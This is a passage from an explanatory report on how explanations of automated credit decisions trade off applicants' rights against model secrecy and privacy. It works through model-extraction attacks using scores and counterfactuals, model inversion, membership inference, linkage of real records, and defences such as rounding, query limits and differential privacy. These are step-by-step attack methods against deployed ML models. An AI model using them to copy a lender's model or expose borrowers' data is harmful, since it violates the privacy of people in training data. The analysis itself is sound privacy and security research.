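The second of these could be read broadly. A lender could argue that any detail about how it scores income would help applicants lie about theirs. That argument has some force for the weights and the threshold, but none for Ana's own record, since telling her that her file contains a missed payment doesn't help her deceive anyone.

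In the EU, a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret has to show that part to an authority or a court. California has a similar exception, but the business first decides for itself what to withhold, and its decision stands unless the regulator or someone else challenges it. An applicant who receives a thin explanation may not be able to tell whether the business is protecting a secret or has made little effort to explain.

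Ana would probably get nothing from these rules, even though they mention lending. California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law and much of what the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, and a typical loan application falls under one or both. The rules matter more to someone rejected by an employer or landlord who used a similar score. That person could request the logic and the result under the new rules, and could use the state's general right of access to request their data, which they would need to find a false entry.

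### Colorado

On 6 October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law published an interim draft of the rules under the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on the draft on 24 October about the kind of detail that Ana needs. She summarises it in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026).

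Thornhill objects to notices that name only a category of data. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew. In the same comment, Thornhill asks for separate explanations of what produced the model's output and why the organisation acted on it, which would help where a loan officer made the final decision. Thornhill also proposes that reviewers have authority to change decisions and that the organisation keep records, made at the time, of what the reviewers considered.

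These are one person's proposals, and the department has not adopted them. But Ana would find her error more easily if the lender gave her a recorded fact rather than a category. Every applicant has a payment history, so if the lender wrote only "payment history", she might assume that hers was too short. If it wrote "one missed payment, in March", she would know which bank statement to look for.

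## How explanations let outsiders copy a model

A letter telling Ana about "one missed payment, in March" would give her what she needs but reveal almost nothing to a rival lender. Other disclosures reveal parts of the lender's formula, and outsiders who collect enough of them can rebuild it. This is model extraction, which means building a close copy of a model from its answers, without seeing its code, parameters or training data.

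### How good a copy is

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the copy and the original make the same decision. For an original *f*, a copy *g* and a set of test cases,

fidelity = (number of cases *x* where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (total number of cases)

Accuracy, by contrast, compares a model's decisions with what happened. If Ana's lender refuses someone who would have repaid, a faithful copy makes the same mistake. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, write that a thief who wants to use the model cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack, such as inferring facts about the people in the training data, cares about fidelity.

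A copy's fidelity depends on the cases used to test it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured fidelity both on realistic data and on points drawn evenly from all possible inputs. A copy could match Ana's lender on nearly every real applicant and still fail on someone with an income of 10,000 euros and debts of 900,000, but that failure would matter little to a rival. High fidelity can also mean little, because if a lender accepts 90% of applicants, a "copy" that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 90%.

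### What Ana's lender would give away

Suppose a rival knows that Ana's lender adds up weighted features, but doesn't know the four weights, the threshold, or whether the formula includes a constant. The rival learns from Ana's record and refusal which features count and that one combination of values fails. Countless formulas would produce the same result, so showing Ana her record reveals almost nothing about the weights.

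Exact scores leak far more. Ana's own score and four what-if queries are enough:

| File | Score | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's file as recorded | 39 | A starting point |
| Income of 31 instead of 30 | 41 | Each thousand euros of income adds 2 |
| Debts of 7 instead of 6 | 36 | Each thousand euros of debt takes away 3 |
| Four years at the address instead of three | 43 | Each year adds 4 |
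| No missed payments instead of one | 54 | Each missed payment takes away 15 |

These weights alone give Ana's file a score of 39, so the constant must be zero. Finding five unknowns takes five equations, and each query must add new information, so five queries about income would not be enough. If the lender also says which files it would accept, the rival knows that the threshold is above 43 and no higher than 54. If the threshold is a whole number, four more queries will find it.

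The last query in the table is the one that proves Ana's case, and it would do so just as well if the lender answered "accepted" and left out the score. The rival would then learn only that a missed payment lowers a score by at least as much as Ana's fell short of the cutoff.

Counterfactual explanations leak the weights in a different form. Suppose the lender gives Ana the exact change in each feature that would have been enough:

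- 5,500 euros more income closes the gap, so each thousand is worth 1/5.5, or 2/11, of her shortfall.
- About 3,670 euros less debt closes it, so each thousand is worth 3/11.
- 2.75 more years at her address close it, so each year is worth 4/11.
- One fewer missed payment more than closes it, so a missed payment costs at least the whole shortfall. (The true figure is 15/11.)

The rival doesn't know that the shortfall is 11 points, but it doesn't need to, because multiplying the weights and the shortfall by the same positive number changes no decision. It can already predict the lender's decision on anyone with exactly one missed payment, and one more letter would give it the rest of the formula. If an applicant with Ana's debts and time at an address but no missed payments learns that she needs an income of 28,000 euros, the rival can compare this with the 35,500 Ana needs. The difference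 shows that a missed payment lowers the score as much as a 7,500-euro drop in income, which is 15/11 of Ana's shortfall.

The lender could round the income change up to 6,000 euros. Ana would lose almost nothing, and the rival would know only that the true change is more than 5,000 and at most 6,000, which puts the weight between 1/6 and 1/5 of the shortfall. But the rival could ask again from a different starting income. At 29,500 euros the rounded answer is again 6,000, so the income required is at most 35,500, and the first answer already showed that it is above 35,000. Each well-chosen query halves the remaining range, so rounding only slows the rival down.

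### From predictions to explanations, 2016 to 2024

Tramèr and colleagues studied online services that let customers train a model and sell its predictions to others. They attacked models in their own accounts and public ones they could query. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and anyone who receives the exact probability can turn it back into the sum. An outsider can therefore copy a model with *d* features from *d* + 1 answers, which is five for the model Ana's lender uses. The logistic models they tested had more features than the lender's and took 41 queries on average.

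Decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no questions, don't produce a smooth score. The researchers instead used the confidence value at the end of each branch to identify which branch a case had taken, then varied one feature at a time to see where the branch changed. They needed 1,150 queries to copy a tree trained on the German Credit data.

When a service returned only its decision, copying a linear model took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. Training a copy and then querying the cases where it was least certain took fewer, reaching more than 99% agreement with 827 queries. Even with exact probabilities, small neural networks took an average of 5,410 queries to copy at over 99.9% agreement, and with decisions alone, 108,200 queries gave about 99%.

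Explanations can sharply reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied gradients, which show how much a model's output would change after a tiny change in each input. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals them all. In tests on images of handwritten digits, copying the simplest model took one gradient query instead of 784 ordinary ones, and copying a larger network took 10 instead of 1,000. Averaging the gradients over nearby inputs, a common way to make such explanations clearer, gave practically no protection against copying. For Ana's lender, the gradient would be the list of points per feature that applicants could demand under the generous reading of the EU court's ruling in CK's case.

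Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. For each query, they got a decision and one counterfactual, and they trained the copy on both. With 250 queries the copies reached at least about 90% fidelity, and with 1,000 they reached 94% on income, 93% on reoffending and 98% on default. When the attacker didn't know what typical data looked like and queried random inputs, 1,000 queries gave only about 85% fidelity on the income data.

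Copies trained on decisions alone did worse, even with up to 8,059 queries. That comparison probably overstates how much counterfactuals help. On the reoffending data, the fidelity of the decision-only copy rose from 71% to 85% when the researchers tried other network designs, so part of the gap came from the original copy's design.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) addresses a weakness in training a copy on counterfactuals. The copy's boundary tends to fall midway between a refused file and its counterfactual, although the true boundary runs close to the counterfactual. In the paper's method, the outsider submits the counterfactual as a new case and asks for its counterfactual, which gives two points close to the boundary on opposite sides. If the model is linear, one such pair is enough to copy it exactly, because the midpoint lies on the boundary and the line between the two points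 is perpendicular to it. But the method requires the lender to provide counterfactuals for acceptances as well as refusals, and few accepted applicants ask for them.

Dissanayake and Dutta showed in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that explaining only refusals doesn't prevent copying. They trained the copy to treat a counterfactual as a point at or just past the model's decision boundary. With 400 queries, they reached a fidelity of 94% to 99% on four real datasets, compared with 89% to 92% for the older method.

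The researchers also worked out how fast the copy's error shrinks as queries accumulate. The straight line from a refused file to its nearest counterfactual, the closest file the model would accept, meets the boundary at a right angle, so the copier learns both where the boundary is and which way it runs at that point. If the accepted files form a convex region with a smooth edge, the error after *n* random queries shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−2/(*d*−1)), where *d* is the number of features. At exactly that rate, halving the error takes 4 times as many queries with five features and 1,024 times as many with 21. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, which fell faster in the researchers' own tests, so a lender can't rely on a large number of features to prevent copying.

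### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives exact results for linear models, which banks favour partly because regulators want explainable models. The number of counterfactuals needed to copy such a model depends on how the lender measures the distance between two files.

With ordinary straight-line distance, one letter is enough to show how the weights of the features allowed to change compare. If Ana's missed payment is held fixed, the nearest acceptable file, measured in the units of her lender's formula, has an income of about 30,760 euros, debts of 4,860 euros and 4.5 years at the address. In those units, income changes by +0.76, debts by −1.14 and years at the address by +1.52. These changes are in the ratio 2 to −3 to 4, and so are the three weights. If the missed payment could vary too, one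 letter would show how all four weights compare, but the nearest acceptable file would include a fraction of a missed payment.

Other distances, such as the one proposed by Wachter and colleagues, add up the changes feature by feature. Copying the model then takes up to one more counterfactual than there are features, or five for Ana's lender. The short, readable letters that these distances tend to produce therefore also reveal less about the model. A lender can also send "robust" counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin so that small changes in the data don't undo the acceptance. Copying then takes up to twice as many queries, or ten for Ana's lender, of which five return robust counterfactuals and five return only the decision on a file.

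Decision trees can be copied too. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, Khouna and colleagues' Tree Reconstruction Attack recovers trees and random forests (large collections of trees) exactly, often with far fewer queries than the 2016 method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the attack's designers judge its efficiency by comparing the number of queries it uses with the number an ideal strategist who already knew the model would need.

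Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that this attack needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within limits the copier sets, which real services rarely offer. A lender would come close if it let applicants say which features they could change and by how much. Such a tool would help people seeking recourse, so the risk is plausible.

Explanations do not always help outsiders copy a model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats explanations as a way to copy models with fewer queries. Magara and colleagues tested this by analyzing Autolycus, an attack that uses LIME and SHAP, another tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Autolycus changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and queries the model again. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, this worked no better overall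 than changing features at random.

LIME also reports the range a person's value falls into, such as an income between two cut-off points. Using these cut-offs raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But by default they are the quartiles of some background data, so a copier with similar data can calculate them. The researchers then built an attack that used no explanations, and on models with continuous features its fidelity was 7 points higher than that of Autolycus with full explanations. Copying was easier in their attack because the copier had realistic data, received exact probabilities and knew what type of model it was copying.

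These results suggest that a list of main reasons, like the one American lenders send, gives little extra help to a rival that can already obtain the model's scores. The study didn't test lenders' letters, and it doesn't cover counterfactuals, which show where the model's decision changes.

### How far a query budget goes

A limit on what-if queries is meant to prevent copying. But if Ana's lender allows five queries per person and returns exact scores, Ana alone could work out the lender's formula. For other models, applicants would have to pool their answers. If the lender refuses 10,000 people while the same model is in use, together they could collect 50,000 answers.

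| Model copied | What each answer contained | Answers needed | People needed at five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's lender's formula | Exact score | 5 | 1 |
| Logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | Exact probability | 41 | 9 |
| Small neural networks, 94–99% fidelity (Dissanayake and Dutta) | Decision, plus a counterfactual if refused | 400 | 80 |
| Small neural networks, 93–98% fidelity (Aïvodji and colleagues) | Decision and a counterfactual | 1,000 | 200 |
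| German Credit decision tree (Tramèr and colleagues) | Decision and confidence value | 1,150 | 230 |
| Linear models (Tramèr and colleagues) | Decision only | 2,050 | 410 |
| Small neural networks, over 99.9% fidelity (Tramèr and colleagues) | Exact probabilities | 5,410 | 1,082 |
| Neural networks, about 99% fidelity (Tramèr and colleagues) | Decision only | 108,200 | 21,640 |

Only the last attack needs more than 50,000 answers. But the copier would have that many only if every refused applicant shared her answers. If one in a hundred did, the copier would have 500, enough for the third attack in the table but not for the fourth. The researchers could also choose cases from across the whole range of inputs, while most applicants would ask about small changes to their own files. And whenever the lender retrains its model, the old answers describe a model it no longer uses.

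Cutting the budget from five queries to one would do little to prevent copying, because the 10,000 applicants would still have 10,000 answers between them, enough for every attack except the last. One query would be enough for Ana, but not for someone who suspects that both her race and her sex counted against her. The content of each answer matters more than the number of answers each person gets. Copying a linear model took 50 times as many answers when they gave only the decision as when they gave exact probabilities.

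### What the defences cost an honest applicant

Rounding does some applicants no harm but leaves others without evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on copying logistic models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the model's decisions. Rounding to three or four places seriously weakened the attack on most of the decision trees they tested.

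Ana could prove her case without a score, but rounded scores could hide discrimination from the earlier applicant who scored 40. Her lender adds 6 points for being white and 6 for being male. If it rounds scores down to the nearest ten, changing either factor alone raises her score to 46 but still returns 40, so she sees no sign that either one counts. A lender could give most people rounded scores and let a case worker see exact ones when someone alleges discrimination.

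Aïvodji and colleagues warn that a copier can get around a per-account query limit by opening many accounts. Identity checks prevent this fairly well. Ana's lender already knows who she is, so it can tie her queries to her application without burdening her. Identity checks work less well for representatives, because a consumer adviser with 200 refused clients could legitimately collect 1,000 answers, as many as Aïvodji and colleagues used. Capping queries per adviser would hurt the people who most need help, but requiring advisers to keep the answers confidential would barely affect their clients.

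Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of questions. It works poorly against small attacks, because the copier can choose all its questions in advance and spread them over many accounts, where they look like anyone else's. It may also flag an applicant who changes one feature at a time to find out what went wrong, because a copier of a linear model would ask exactly the same questions. This would do little harm if an alert led only to a phone call, but a lender that cut off access automatically could stop a careful applicant from asking any more questions.

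In their DualCF paper, Wang and colleagues suggest explaining only refusals, not approvals. Refused applicants lose nothing by this, but Dissanayake and Dutta's results show that it isn't enough to prevent copying. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding superfluous features to the model and its explanations to mislead copiers. That would mislead applicants too, and some would waste their appeal on a feature that hardly matters.

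Dissanayake and Dutta also found that after 200 queries, copies had a fidelity of only 82% when one method of generating realistic counterfactuals was used, against 96% with the closest counterfactuals. That method often puts counterfactuals well past the boundary, so a lender that used it would often tell people to change more than they need to. Some owners instead give a model a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets them recognise a copy later. A watermark does applicants little harm, but it helps only if the copier offers the copy to the public, and a rival lender would use it privately.

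### Who would copy a credit model?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as experiments, and none targeted a model that a lender was using. Whether anyone would attack such a model depends on what they would gain.

Tramèr and colleagues list three motives for copying a model: to avoid paying for predictions, to learn about the training data, and to evade a system such as a spam filter. The first hardly applies to Ana's lender, which sells loans, not predictions. It fits a credit bureau better, but a bureau's formula has limited use without its records on millions of people. SCHUFA already lets people work out their own scores, which suggests it doesn't consider a secret formula essential to its business. The other two motives concern privacy and gaming the system, which raise separate questions.

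An established rival has its own repayment records and can train a model with standard methods. With a copy, it could also see whom Ana's lender narrowly refuses and offer those people loans. This would help the rival somewhat, but it is also ordinary competition, and some of those applicants would welcome the loans.

A new lender would gain more, because it has no repayment records and would have to lend for years to collect them. A copy would give it much of what the older lender learned from its losses. In the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, copies made with 1,000 queries predicted real outcomes almost as well as the originals. On the credit card data, their accuracy was about 80.5%, against 80.7% for the original. A lender that expected others to copy its model would therefore have less reason to pay for a good one, which is the best argument that copying does harm. The argument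 is weaker for a formula like the one Ana's lender uses, which is cheap to develop and resembles many others. A new lender could also buy scores from a credit bureau more easily than it could recruit 200 refused applicants.

A loan broker can also learn about a lender's model from ordinary applications, because it sees what its clients submit and whom each lender accepts. It can collect a few thousand decisions this way without receiving any explanations, though it would probably need more cases than the researchers did because it can't choose them as freely. Refusing to explain decisions therefore does little to stop a broker, but it does more to stop an outsider without such records, who could copy a linear model from a handful of exact counterfactuals but would otherwise need hundreds or thousands of decisions.

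Copying a model can also help applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that people could pool what they know to estimate their chances before they apply, which matters because applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score. Ana could run her corrected file through a copy of the lender's model and learn that she should have got the loan, though the lender would still have to rerun its own model before reversing the refusal.

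## What explanations reveal about people in the training data

A lender that explains its decisions may give away other people's secrets as well as its own. It worked out its formula from the records of past borrowers, who have no part in Ana's dispute and may never hear of it. There are three main risks:

- Model inversion: someone uses a model's answers to infer a sensitive fact about a person, or to reconstruct a typical record.
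- Membership inference: someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- Linkage: an explanation contains a real person's record, and a reader recognises whose it is.

### Working backwards from a score

Suppose a landlord wants to know whether his tenant Emil has ever missed a payment. He knows that Emil earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has lived at his address for five years, and he has made Emil show him the score Ana's lender gave him. Without missed payments, Emil would score 80 − 30 + 20 = 70. A score of 55 means one missed payment, and 40 means two. If the landlord knew only that the lender had accepted Emil, he couldn't tell whether Emil had missed one, because 70 and 55 both pass.

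The same arithmetic can recover personal data from an explanation. If Ana's letter lists her points as 60, −18, 12 and −15, anyone who reads it and knows the formula can divide 60 by 2 and learn that she earns 30,000 euros. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes similar attacks on Shapley values, the figures that SHAP calculates for each feature. Researchers used these attacks to reconstruct people's private data from the explanations that commercial services return.

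Real models usually leave several possibilities open, so an attacker looks for the most likely one. Fredrikson and others introduced model inversion in 2014 in a study of personalised medicine, using a linear model to infer patients' genetic data. The attacker knows a patient's dose and some ordinary facts about her. He tries each possible genetic variant in the model and prefers variants that are common and would lead to that dose.

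*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks that use confidence values, the probabilities that many services return with each answer. The attacks target decision trees built from lifestyle surveys and networks that recognise faces. To attack a face recognition network, the attacker starts with a name and adjusts an image until the model is as confident as possible that it shows that person. This can produce a recognisable face because each category in the model is a single person. Ana's lender has only two categories, accepted and refused, and a typical accepted customer is a blend of thousands of people.

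Some inversion attacks reveal nothing specific to the training data. Emil's landlord would get the right answer even if the lender had never used Emil's record to train its model. Likewise, a link between a gene and a dose is a medical finding that a doctor could use to make the same guess about a patient who took no part in the study. One test is whether the guesses are better for people in the training data than for similar people outside it. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) leaves attribute inference out of its comparison of attacks because it doesn't directly depend on access to the training data. Emil still suffers a real loss of privacy, which keeping his score from the landlord would prevent but deleting his record from the training data wouldn't.

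### Was this person in the data?

Membership inference concerns the training data itself, and how much it matters depends on whose records the data contains. Learning that Ana's neighbour is in a bank's data reveals only that she once borrowed there, but learning that she is in the data of a debt charity that trained a model on its clients reveals that she was in serious financial trouble. Müssener and colleagues give the example of a study that included only people with particular heart conditions.

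These attacks mostly exploit overfitting, which happens when a model learns the quirks of its training records along with the general pattern. An overfitted model makes more confident predictions about people in its training data than about other people. Training also tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations reveal that someone is a member of the training data. They mainly used gradients, the same explanations that Milli and colleagues used to copy models. When a model assigns a very high probability to its prediction for someone, small changes to her data hardly affect its output, so the numbers in her gradient are small and vary little. The attacker guesses that she is a member if the variance of these numbers is below a cutoff. Half of the people in each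 test were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. Müssener and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 60%. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. On census and diabetes records, which have far fewer features, the models were about as accurate on new records as on training records, and no attack did better than guessing.

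Attacks on LIME explanations and on averaged gradients also did no better than guessing, even on the shopping and hospital data. Averaging had given practically no protection against copying a model, but here it seems to have hidden who was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues suspect both methods resisted the attacks only because they test the model on unrealistic inputs, which can make the explanations less faithful.

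The gradient attack cannot work against Ana's lender, because every applicant has the same gradient whether or not their record was in the training data.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) was the first paper to use counterfactuals to infer whether someone was in the training data. If training pushes the decision boundary away from people in the data, a refused person who was in it should need a larger change to be accepted than a similar person who wasn't. The attacker needs only one counterfactual for the person in question. In a stronger version, the attacker also trains models on similar data that excludes the person, to see how large a change they would normally need.

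*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires no contact with the model. The attacker collects counterfactuals that other people have received and checks whether they lie unusually close to the target's record, compared with a small reference sample of similar people. The attack combines six measures of closeness.

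The table gives the chance that each attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Data | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Babaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 0.49–0.68 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 |
| Diabetes (hospital patients) | 0.50–0.51 | not tested |
| ACS Income (newer census incomes) | not tested | 0.51 |
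| COMPAS (defendants) | not tested | 0.60–0.69 |

Most of these results are barely better than guessing. COMPAS is the smallest dataset, with 6,172 people, and Babaei and colleagues think models memorise more when trained on fewer records. They also repeated the earlier attack on the HELOC data and scored only 0.47 to 0.48. The leak Pawelczyk and colleagues found there may therefore depend on how they trained the model or generated the counterfactuals.

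An attack that performs poorly on average can still expose a few people. On the HELOC data, the best version by Pawelczyk and colleagues identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who weren't. If half of the people tested are in the training data, 84% of those flagged are in it. But in a town where one resident in a hundred is in the data, only about 5% of those flagged would be.

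*Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) warns that with enough queries, attackers could use the methods of Pawelczyk and colleagues to reconstruct the training data. That would be much harder than testing whether a known person's record is in the data, because the attacker would have to guess a complete record before testing it.

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, attacks worked better as the number of features increased. A larger neural network was no easier to attack than a smaller one with 50 features, but much easier with 150. A scorecard with ten features and 100,000 borrowers is therefore a poor target. A large network that an employer trained on a few hundred past applicants, with hundreds of features for each, would be at greater risk.

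### When the explanation is someone else's record

Suppose the lender's software looks up the accepted customer most similar to Ana instead of calculating a counterfactual. Her letter says that the lender accepted someone in her village with an income of 36,000 euros, debts of 6,000, three years at the same address and one missed payment. If Ana knows only one person who moved to the village three years ago, she now knows what he earns and owes, and that he once missed a payment.

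In *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack, though Ana has only read her letter. Developers have a sensible reason for using real customers' records, because a calculated counterfactual can describe an impossible person, like the law student with a grade average of 8.4.

An attacker can also collect such records in bulk. Müssener and colleagues set DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, to return only training records. Anyone who submits invented applications to a system like this gets a real person's record each time. When the system explained a prediction by showing the most similar training records, the researchers could tell with 100% accuracy whether someone was in the data, because the closest match for anyone in the data was their own record.

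Charts can leak records too. An "individual conditional expectation" chart has one line for each person in the training data, showing how the model's output for that person would change if one feature varied. There is a chart for every feature, and each of a person's lines passes through her actual output at her real value for that feature. An attacker can find the output that all her lines share and read her data off the axes. This attack recovered many records from neural networks, few from random forests and none from decision trees, which gave too few different outputs to tell people apart. A lender that published these charts to be open about its model could expose its customers' data even if it answered no queries.

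Müssener and colleagues removed duplicate records before their tests, which may make people look easier to identify than they are, because a record that fits several people reveals less about any one of them. About two thirds of the rows were duplicates in the version of the census data that kept only numbers. When Babaei and colleagues tested DiCE, each counterfactual it took from the COMPAS data matched about three training records on average. On the HELOC data, which has 23 features, the average was below one.

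Explanations are often more likely to reveal the training records of people who differ from the majority. Shokri and colleagues studied explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a prediction. In a logistic model trained on 2,000 people from the census data, 21% of those people appeared among the top five records in the explanations of their own predictions. The figure was 40% for people in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but only 16% for Black people. In the hospital data, the overall figure was 63%, but it was 100% for children under ten, who made up 0.2% of the patients. An explanation meant to protect a minority from discrimination could therefore compromise the privacy of some of its members.

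### Invented people and vaguer answers

The simplest protection against linkage is to avoid showing an applicant any other customer's record. The lender can instead take Ana's own record, raise her income to 35,500 euros and leave everything else unchanged. The resulting example contains no one else's data, and it puts Ana at no disadvantage.

Invented counterfactuals don't always prevent membership inference. On the COMPAS data, Babaei and colleagues found the largest leak with Wachter and colleagues' method, although none of its counterfactuals matched a training record. On the HELOC data, the small leaks came from counterfactuals based on real records.

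Goethals and colleagues keep the real records but replace exact values with ranges, so that each counterfactual is *k*-anonymous, meaning it fits at least *k* people in the data. Ana's letter might describe someone with an income of 34,000 to 38,000 euros, debts of 5,000 to 7,000, three years at the address and one missed payment.

Some people in those ranges would still fail. Counting in whole thousands, only 10 of the 15 combinations of income and debts reach 50 points. Goethals and colleagues call this share, here 67%, the "pureness" of the explanation. Raising the bottom of the income range to 36,000 would increase pureness to 89%, but fewer customers would fit the ranges. Goethals (2024) reports in her thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, that blurring only the explanations preserves their quality better than blurring the whole dataset.

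Blurring doesn't hide a fact that everyone in the group shares. If Ana's neighbour is one of ten customers who fit the description, she can't tell exactly what he earns, but if all ten missed a payment, she still learns that he did.

### Differential privacy

The defences so far work against particular attacks. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn from the presence of one person's record, whatever else the attacker knows. A procedure *M* adds randomness to its results, and it is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set of results *S*,

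Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with someone's record as without it, so the result reveals little about whether that person was in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

Each answer uses up some privacy, and the values of ε add up. If a lender gives ten answers with ε = 0.1 each, the total is 1, and the results could now be up to 2.72 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a limit on how well any attacker can then do at their membership test:

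balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attacker identifies correctly. It can be at most 55% after one of these answers and 82% after ten. A lender that wants to guarantee the 55% limit has to stop after one answer or add more noise to each. The total ε that the lender allows is its privacy budget. This total covers everyone's questions together, while a query budget limits one applicant's questions.

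Suppose a tenant asks how many of the tenants her lender accepted later defaulted. One person can change this number by at most 1, and the standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget used on the answer. If the lender uses its whole budget of 1 on this question, the answer will be off by 1 on average. If it divides the budget evenly among ten such questions, each answer will be off by 10 on average. An error of 10 is tolerable if 50 of 1,000 tenants defaulted, but it makes the answer useless if 2 of 40 did. Small groups, which most need protection, therefore get the least useful figures.

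Adding noise to individual explanations would be worse. If 10,000 refused applicants shared a privacy budget of 1, each answer would get an ε of 0.0001. Even modest noise could make Ana's evidence unreliable. If the lender added noise with an average size of 5 points to her what-if result, her corrected score of 54 would come back below 50 about 22% of the time. Noise in a counterfactual would give half of the applicants an income figure that was too low, and they would still be refused after reaching it.

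The lender can avoid this by adding the noise during training. Only training then uses the privacy budget, and anything calculated from the finished model and an applicant's own data uses no more of it, however many people ask. Ana's what-if query would return the exact result under the model the lender used when it refused her. The privacy guarantee holds only if the explanation software doesn't go back to the training records, so it couldn't look up the nearest accepted customer in them.

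Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training can make a model noticeably less accurate and may require applicants to change more to be accepted. The noise is another arbitrary factor, like the random seed in Carla's case, and it could decide whether a borderline applicant gets the loan.

More recent work confirms that privacy has a price. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) builds differential privacy into a program that generates counterfactuals, which lowers their quality. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, combine differential privacy with active learning, a way of choosing the most useful records so that the model needs fewer of them. They describe a three-way trade-off between leakage, accuracy and the quality of explanations. (The "privacy" in the title of *Counterfactual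 Explanation at Will, with Zero Privacy Leakage* (2024) is the model owner's, because the paper's guarantee is against copying the model.)

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the difference that one person's record makes. Emil's landlord can work out the missed payment from Emil's score whether or not Emil's record was in the training data, so the guarantee wouldn't stop the landlord. *Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* (2024) argues for qualifying the claim, often made by advocates of differential privacy, that it neutralises linkage attacks automatically, whatever other data an attacker has.

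### Which evidence exposes other people?

Most of what Ana needs carries little or no risk of this kind.

| What the lender discloses | Whom it could expose |
|---|---|
| The applicant's own record | Normally nobody else |
| A short formula based on thousands of records, and what-if results from it | Almost nobody |
| Counterfactuals from a complex model trained on few people | People in the training data |
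| Results for groups | People in small groups |
| Real comparison cases | The people in those cases |
| The training data | Everyone in it |

Even the first row has exceptions. Ana's file might contain a debt she shares with a former partner, or a court judgment against a stranger with the same name. Showing her the judgment would reveal something about the stranger, but the lender has already counted it against her, and she can't have it removed if she doesn't know about it. The lender could leave out details she doesn't need, such as the stranger's address.

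Group results can expose someone when two sets of figures differ by one person. Suppose a lender reports that 3 of its 12 borrowers in a village have defaulted, then one borrower moves away and the lender reports 2 of 11. Anyone who knows who moved can tell that this person defaulted. The lender could prevent this by reporting on larger areas, and a tenant could still use those figures to compare tenants with homeowners.

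Comparison cases are harder to replace. A refused tenant may want to show that the lender accepted a homeowner whose circumstances were otherwise the same as hers. If the lender's model uses housing status, a what-if query that changes "tenant" to "homeowner" avoids involving a real homeowner, but it shows only how the model would treat such a person. If loan officers sometimes overrule the model, or if she suspects that the lender doesn't follow its stated formula, she needs evidence from real decisions, like the other people's scores in CK's case. An official could check that evidence on her behalf.

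## Gaming, evasion and the case for secrecy

A lender may also worry about how applicants will use an explanation. Ben's file matches Ana's, except that he really did miss a payment. If he learned that each year at an address adds 4 points, he could claim six years instead of three. His score would rise from 39 to 51, and the lender would grant a loan that it should refuse by its own standard. This is gaming, which means changing a model's inputs without changing what the model is meant to measure, in this case the chance that Ben will repay.

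### Gaming, improvement and fraud

Ben could also reach 51 by paying off 4,000 euros of debt. He would then owe less each month and be more likely to repay, so the lender should welcome the change. If he instead moved the debt to his brother for a month and took it back after getting the loan, he would still score 51 but be no more likely to repay than before.

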